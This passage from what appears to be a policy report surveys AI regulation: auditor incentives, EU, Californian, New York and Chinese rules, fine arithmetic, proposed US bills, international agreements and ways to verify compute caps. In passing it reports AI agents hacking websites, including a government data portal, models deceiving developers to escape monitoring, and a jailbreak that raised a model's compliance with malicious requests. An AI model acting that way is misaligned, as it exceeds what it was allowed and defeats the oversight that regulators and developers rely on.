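How the government pays regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* and found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adapt to how closely regulators look, which leaves regulators little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators routinely but withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. This again depends on someone else discovering the miss, as the engineers did in Gujarat by repeating the measurements.

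California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, is close to this idea. The bill would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but developers could use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give them a strong incentive to get certified, but also to find an easy certifier, because a certificate from a lax organisation would be worth as much in court as one from a strict organisation until the attorney general intervened. People harmed by a certified system could lose their claim because the certifier had inspected it poorly.

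AB 1405, a bill by California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would regulate the auditors themselves. Its 2025 version would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. It would forbid them to misrepresent their findings and restrict them from taking jobs with companies they had just audited. These are sensible rules for a profession that has almost none. But the bill would not require companies to hire an auditor, and those that did could still choose and pay their own.

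Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for outside audits by requiring frontier developers to undergo them. Neither Californian bill stops a company from declining such scrutiny. But Gujarat required audits of its industrial plants for years, and auditors still passed most of the plants that were breaking the pollution limit. Auditing improved when someone other than the plant chose the auditor, paid the bill and rechecked the results.

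## What can governments require and enforce?

Unlike private watchdogs, a government can order a company to open its records, correct a fault or withdraw a model, and can punish it for refusing. The table lists the main tools from lightest to heaviest, each with a law in force in December 2026 if one exists.

| Tool | What it does | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing institute | Government scientists test models and publish or share the results | None that compels companies to take part; the British and American institutes work by agreement |
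| Disclosure | Companies publish safety policies and summaries of tests | California's SB 53, EU AI Act |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell the government when something goes seriously wrong | SB 53, EU AI Act |
| Mandatory safeguards | Companies must reduce certain risks, whatever they have promised | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Inspection | Officials demand documents and test a model themselves | EU AI Act |
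| Licensing | Nobody may release a model without permission | None for frontier models in Europe or the US; China's registration of public chatbots comes close |
| Liability | People who suffer harm can sue for damages | General law on negligence and defective products; no special law for frontier models |
| Ban | The law forbids a use or a kind of system | EU AI Act, for certain uses only |

A revised EU directive on liability treats software, including AI, as a product. For software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person has to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

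The EU bans particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Testing institutes without a veto

Britain's AISI has an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models, and neither can block a release. When a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, AISI could report the gap but could not make OpenAI wait.

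An institute's lack of enforcement power has some advantages. A company may show more to scientists who can't fine it, and the institute can start work without waiting for a statute. It can also test open-weight models without the developer's agreement. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI's parent department promotes American technology, which might suggest bias, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

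New York is trying to link testing more closely to law. It has founded an evaluation centre at Binghamton University that will help a state regulator review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes two levels of duty on the makers of general-purpose models. All of them must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as weapons incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. They have to protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

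A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the act, but has to find its own way to prove that it does.

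The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Employees can report violations anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the office about its maker (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*).

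So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself.

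By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check companies' declarations about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on them.

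Four months is too short to call the Commission timid, since its fines have to survive challenges in court. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

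### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. SB 53 follows a model called "trust but verify", which the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, explains in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence about those practices so that public bodies can check their claims.

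The law applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

All developers above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The penalty clause covers only large developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of their own framework.

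That last rule gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary, but it also encourages companies to make vague ones. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training at a certain level of capability.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature rewrote it to match California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that both states now require the same content in frameworks and transparency reports.

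New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and the regulator doesn't decide whether the model is safe.

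SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers and copied files without injuring anybody. The California State Assembly acknowledged in its analysis of the bill that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

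This weakens a law meant to collect evidence. Near misses are more common than disasters, and regulators can learn from them before anyone dies. Starting in 2028, New York's regulator will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summaries may cover few of them.

### China

China regulates AI services mainly through the Cyberspace Administration, which also polices the internet. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch.

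Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 from it, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

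Chinese officials use these powers often. By March 2025 they had registered 346 services, and in a campaign that spring they took action against more than 3,500 AI products. But many of the forbidden answers are political, since the rules require content to uphold "core socialist values". A model can pass this assessment and still be good at hacking. China's guidance on loss of control and other extreme risks is mostly voluntary.

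| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Public service that could influence opinion |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a framework and obey it | Same, plus registration | Pass an assessment and register before launch |
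| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours | As little as 4 hours for serious incidents, under general cybersecurity rules |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | About $1.4 million under the Cybersecurity Law |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No | Not for being unsafe | Yes |
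| Known enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information | No known fines | Not yet in force | Registrations, removals and suspensions |

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### When a fine is large enough

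A company that cares only about money gains by complying when

p × F > s

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, F is the fine and s is what the company saves by breaking the rule. A company with $40 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of $1.2 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine is $300 million. Skipping a $50 million testing programme would then be a bad bet, and would remain one as long as the chance of detection stayed above about 4%.

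The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so at the same chance of detection the expected fine is at most $250,000. The company would earn $1 million in about 13 minutes. Even if California were certain to catch the violation, the fine would be less than a saving of $50 million.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine at a 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
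| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |

SB 1047 would have based fines on the cost of a model's computing power, at up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The figure for SB 1047 therefore assumes a model whose computing power cost $500 million.

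SB 53's fines alone would deter only violations that save a company little money, such as failing to publish a document it has already written. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company would need 1,200 violations to reach the EU maximum. Companies have other reasons to obey, since a proven breach would embarrass them, help people who sue them and encourage legislators to pass a harsher law.

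The EU's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table if the Commission can't check what companies declare. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected fine falls from $300 million to $24 million. Hiring more engineers to inspect models might therefore deter more violations than raising the maximum fine.

An order to stop selling can cost a company more than a fine. If a quarter of the company's sales are in the EU, it earns about $27 million a day there, and an order that kept its models off that market for more than about six weeks would cost it more than the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that he thinks having to stop using a system could hurt more than a single penalty.

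The same calculation applies to liability, with damages in place of the fine. Its main advantage is that officials needn't know in advance which precautions are best, because a company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to work this out for itself. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion risks a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, it faces at most a tenth of the loss. Victims may also struggle to prove which model was responsible. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety regulation works better than liability under these conditions.

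### What Congress might add

No federal law requires American developers to test frontier models before release. Several bills would change this, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
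- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The CLAIM Act would make developers liable for hacking by their agents. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes the draft more broadly, as covering harm from any conduct that would be illegal if a person did it.
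- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover models that a company uses only internally, whereas a licence to release a model could come too late if the model did damage during training or testing. OpenAI supports the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill's June draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years.

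Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on the core of a law or on whether it should replace state rules. Emergency powers and shutdown orders seem more likely to pass than a ban because they have some Republican support, but Trump could still veto them.

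Congress can investigate in the meantime. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. These leaders will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

### What drug approval cost

Medicines are the best-studied case of licensing. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The US largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They could also no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had failed to object in time.

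In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the cost of the amendments. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed most of the drop to the amendments. He also found little sign that they had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He estimated that they harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

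Later researchers questioned both halves of this result. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the US with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. If the US would have had the same decline as Britain without its stricter rules, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, a large increase but much less than the whole decline.

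Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the benefits. The 1962 law made the FDA review drugs that were already on sale, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these products, and the market had not removed them.

Requiring a drug-style licence for AI would probably cause more delay, relative to the life of the product, than it does for drugs. A drug can sell for decades, while a frontier model may lead for only a few months, so a one-year review could outlast its commercial value. Drug regulators also have an agreed method, the randomised trial, and AI evaluators have nothing as reliable for rare catastrophes. On the other hand, a bad model can harm people who never chose to use it, which is less often true of a bad drug.

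### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

Licensing can fail even when the regulator has full power to refuse a licence, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. American airliners need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a survey that year of the Boeing employees doing this work, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

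The fatal fault was in software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Late in the design, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change, so the agency certified the aircraft without properly assessing MCAS.

The FAA was also slow to act once it had evidence. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second plane crashed in March 2019.

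Boeing's losses fit the arithmetic of fines and stop orders. It agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, while the 20-month grounding cost it around $20 billion. Yet the prospect of such a loss had not made Boeing careful enough, presumably because its managers thought a grounding very unlikely. A company that underestimates p by enough will take the risk even when F is very large.

Delegation is hard to avoid because AI regulators will have few experts for years, and SB 53 and the EU AI Act both rely heavily on companies' own tests. The MAX case suggests regulators who delegate should still decide which changes are important enough to need a fresh assessment, and should have direct access to the engineers who know about them. Drawing on experience in aviation and finance, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, thinks outside assessments become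 "a checkbox exercise" unless they are backed by mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities.

### Acting before the evidence exists

Critics say that legislators understand AI too poorly to regulate it. Computing thresholds give them some support. A rough estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of active parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took

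6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's, though the model competed with the best of its day. Thresholds based on computing power will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Legislators use them because a company can calculate how much computing power it will use before training begins, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computing power in the strictest group if it judges the model capable enough.

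Delay is a more serious problem, because the technology a detailed rule describes may no longer be in use by the time the rule takes effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, have been postponed to December 2027.

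Singer and colleagues call the problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence, such as SB 53, and building later laws on what officials learn. This is sensible when small early harms give warning of larger ones, but it offers little protection if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe.

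Suppose a six-month review delays a model whose benefits are worth $10 billion a year. The delay costs $5 billion. If the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within half a point, so reasonable people will disagree about the review. They should find it easier to agree on rules that require incident reports or protect whistleblowers, which cost far less and are simple to repeal.

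The same reasoning counts against freezing state laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Both have a point, and a federal law could address much of the concern by setting one national standard for catastrophic risks while leaving fraud and children's safety to the states.

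### Captured regulators and departing companies

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for information, and may want to work for them later, can come to see problems as the companies do. AI has a small pool of experts, and they change employers often. Since working on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under the law, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report is biased.

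Companies can also shape the law. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act may be sincere, and the bill contains real powers, but a large company can afford audits more easily than a new competitor and would welcome relief from state laws. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design regulation carefully rather than do without it, because a company that regulates itself already controls its regulator. Waiting periods before officials take industry jobs would help, as would publishing inspection results. Letting more than one authority enforce the rules would also help, because a company would have to win over several of them.

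Moving its headquarters would do little to free a company from strict rules, because New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state and the EU's covers any model on the European market. To avoid the rules, a company has to stop serving customers in those places. Some critics expect strict rules to drive companies away, and some companies have held back products for a time. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation.

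There has been no obvious exodus of AI companies from California since SB 53 took effect. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. But half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already there, and SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so this is weak evidence of whether companies would leave over a strict law.

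Restricting market access is less effective at controlling open-weight models. The EU can ban a company from offering one in Europe, but people there can still download it from a server elsewhere, and someone outside Europe can use it to attack a European hospital.

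## What can treaties and other international agreements add?

A country's AI laws mostly bind companies that do business there, but an AI system can cause harm anywhere with an internet connection. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An Australian regulator can't easily inspect the American computers that run such agents.

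A government may also be reluctant to restrain its own developers for fear of falling behind another country, which puts states in the same race as the two companies. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). An agreement could help if it gave each government good reason to believe that the other was holding back too.

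International agreements differ greatly in what they require. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A declaration sets out shared aims but does not legally bind governments to pursue them. Technical cooperation involves scientists from several countries comparing methods and results. A crisis channel lets governments reach each other quickly when something goes wrong.

### What exists in December 2026

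| Agreement or body | Kind | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty | Signatories include the EU, the US, Britain, Canada and Japan | Binds states that ratify it, once five have done so |
| New Delhi statement, February 2026 | Declaration | 86 countries, including the US and China | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Declaration | 20 countries and the EU at first, without the US or China | None |
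| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Talks and crisis channel | The US and China | A political understanding |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Technical cooperation and talks | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Advice only |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Technical cooperation | Over 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries and international bodies | None |
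| International network of testing institutes | Technical cooperation | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | None |

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights.

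The convention has large exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet in use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each government can choose to apply the convention's own duties or take "other appropriate measures" instead. The convention could help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a welfare payment, but it does little about a company that trains a dangerous model and has not yet released it.

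Declarations attract more signatures because they require little of the countries that sign them. The New Delhi statement, which followed an international summit, called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that the US signed it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, firmly rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

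The declaration that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September is more specific. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but they did not ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes their boldest idea, a possible UN institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a set capability threshold. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like it to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to enikos.gr's *AI*.

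Press counts of the first signatories differ slightly. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) gives 20 countries and the EU, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 and the European Commission. It matters more that Britain, France, the US and China did not sign. Britain would rather develop standards through the G20 group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

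The signatories still have some leverage. The EU controls access to a large market. The Netherlands, which also signed, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Later that month President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The case for such a channel is strong, because if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack, as Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out.

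The channel won't work well until both sides know when to use it. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash might all count as incidents. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report. Free Press Journal reported that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear in early December. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by Taiwan's UDN, had given 27 November as the date of the next round.

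China also suspended a hotline with the US during a crisis in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the two militaries rarely used it even after agreeing to restore it in 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Regular contact about small incidents would at least show whether the other side answers.

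Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details. Bessent described a more definite understanding about military AI, but gave two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. An AI system that picks a single target for a drone might break the first version but comply with the second.

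Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024 President Biden and Xi similarly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements may influence how each military writes its own rules, but they are weak restraints on the other side because neither can see who or what made a decision inside the other's command post.

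### Shared science

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. Governments, companies and researchers meet yearly at the dialogue to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI. The *International AI Safety Report* also summarises evidence on AI, with more attention to the most capable models, and makes no policy recommendations.

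The testing institutes founded their network in November 2024 and have run joint tests of the same models, including tests in several languages. Joint testing matters to a future treaty because two governments can't agree to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability if their scientists measure it differently. China's absence from the network is therefore a serious gap. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which could begin to narrow that gap.

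### What a binding treaty might limit

The narrowest proposal is a ban on particular uses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that states should start with agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and verification methods that keep up with the technology. A treaty already bans developing biological weapons, so his ban would add little unless it came with better checks.

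*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a treaty enforced through trade restrictions. A new international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. Governments would then have a commercial reason to regulate their developers. The organisation would inspect national regulators rather than thousands of companies.

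The most detailed proposal to stop the race comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that a coalition led by the US and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip from 2022. People could keep using existing models.

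MIRI's cap would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about three times as many operations. The limit of 16 chips also has a logic that a short calculation brings out. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. Sixteen of them would then manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and need

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

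to reach the cap. A developer who hid just below the registration limit would fall hopelessly behind. But if someone found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, five years would become six months. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that makes training more efficient. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since people can do some of that research with a whiteboard and a few chips.

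Other campaigners have called for limits without drafting a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A separate open letter that year called on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. In *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, Semafor doubted that the US or China would agree, and no such agreement exists as the deadline arrives.

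### How inspectors could check

Verifying a cap on training would probably start with chips, because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. Each chip would be registered when it left the factory, owners would report every sale and move, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips in the racks. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips, so new production is fairly easy to track. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to find, and some may already have been smuggled. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

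The next step is to inspect data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, from those that need its consent, such as visits. Satellites are good at finding giant sites, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts and needs a great deal of cooling equipment. But 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in about a month while drawing only about 1.4 megawatts, as much as a large office building. Satellites could therefore help to police a ban on the largest training runs, but a low cap would depend on an almost complete count of chips.

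Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every registered chip. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check n chips at random, the probability that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. This is the same calculation as for clean tests, and it has the same weakness, because a random sample of declared chips can't include undeclared ones.

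Inspectors also need to know what chips have been used for. Developers can already report how much computing power a training run used, and the American and European thresholds assume that they will, but checking those reports is harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a method in which chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and code. An inspector could then rerun a random stretch of the training and see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. The snapshots would have to be tamper-proof, and the rerun would have to take place where inspectors could not steal the model. Reinforcement learning makes checking harder, because the model generates large amounts of text while it learns, and from outside that can look like a chatbot answering customers.

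The last source of evidence is the people involved, since a big secret project needs hundreds of engineers. If 500 of them each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. Real secrets can last much longer, because everyone on the project faces the same threats and may share the same loyalties. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from the 1970s in breach of a treaty, and the first senior scientist to defect from it, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in 1989.

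| Method | Usable now | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and customs records, estimates of factory output | A register that includes chips already sold, access to Chinese factories |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images, electricity data, visits by consent | Finding small hidden sites, protecting secrets during visits |
| Checking training runs | Developers' own reports | Tamper-proof snapshots, reruns that reveal no secrets |
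| Whistleblowers | National reporting channels, intelligence services | Protection for people who report to a foreign or international body |

### How well treaties have worked

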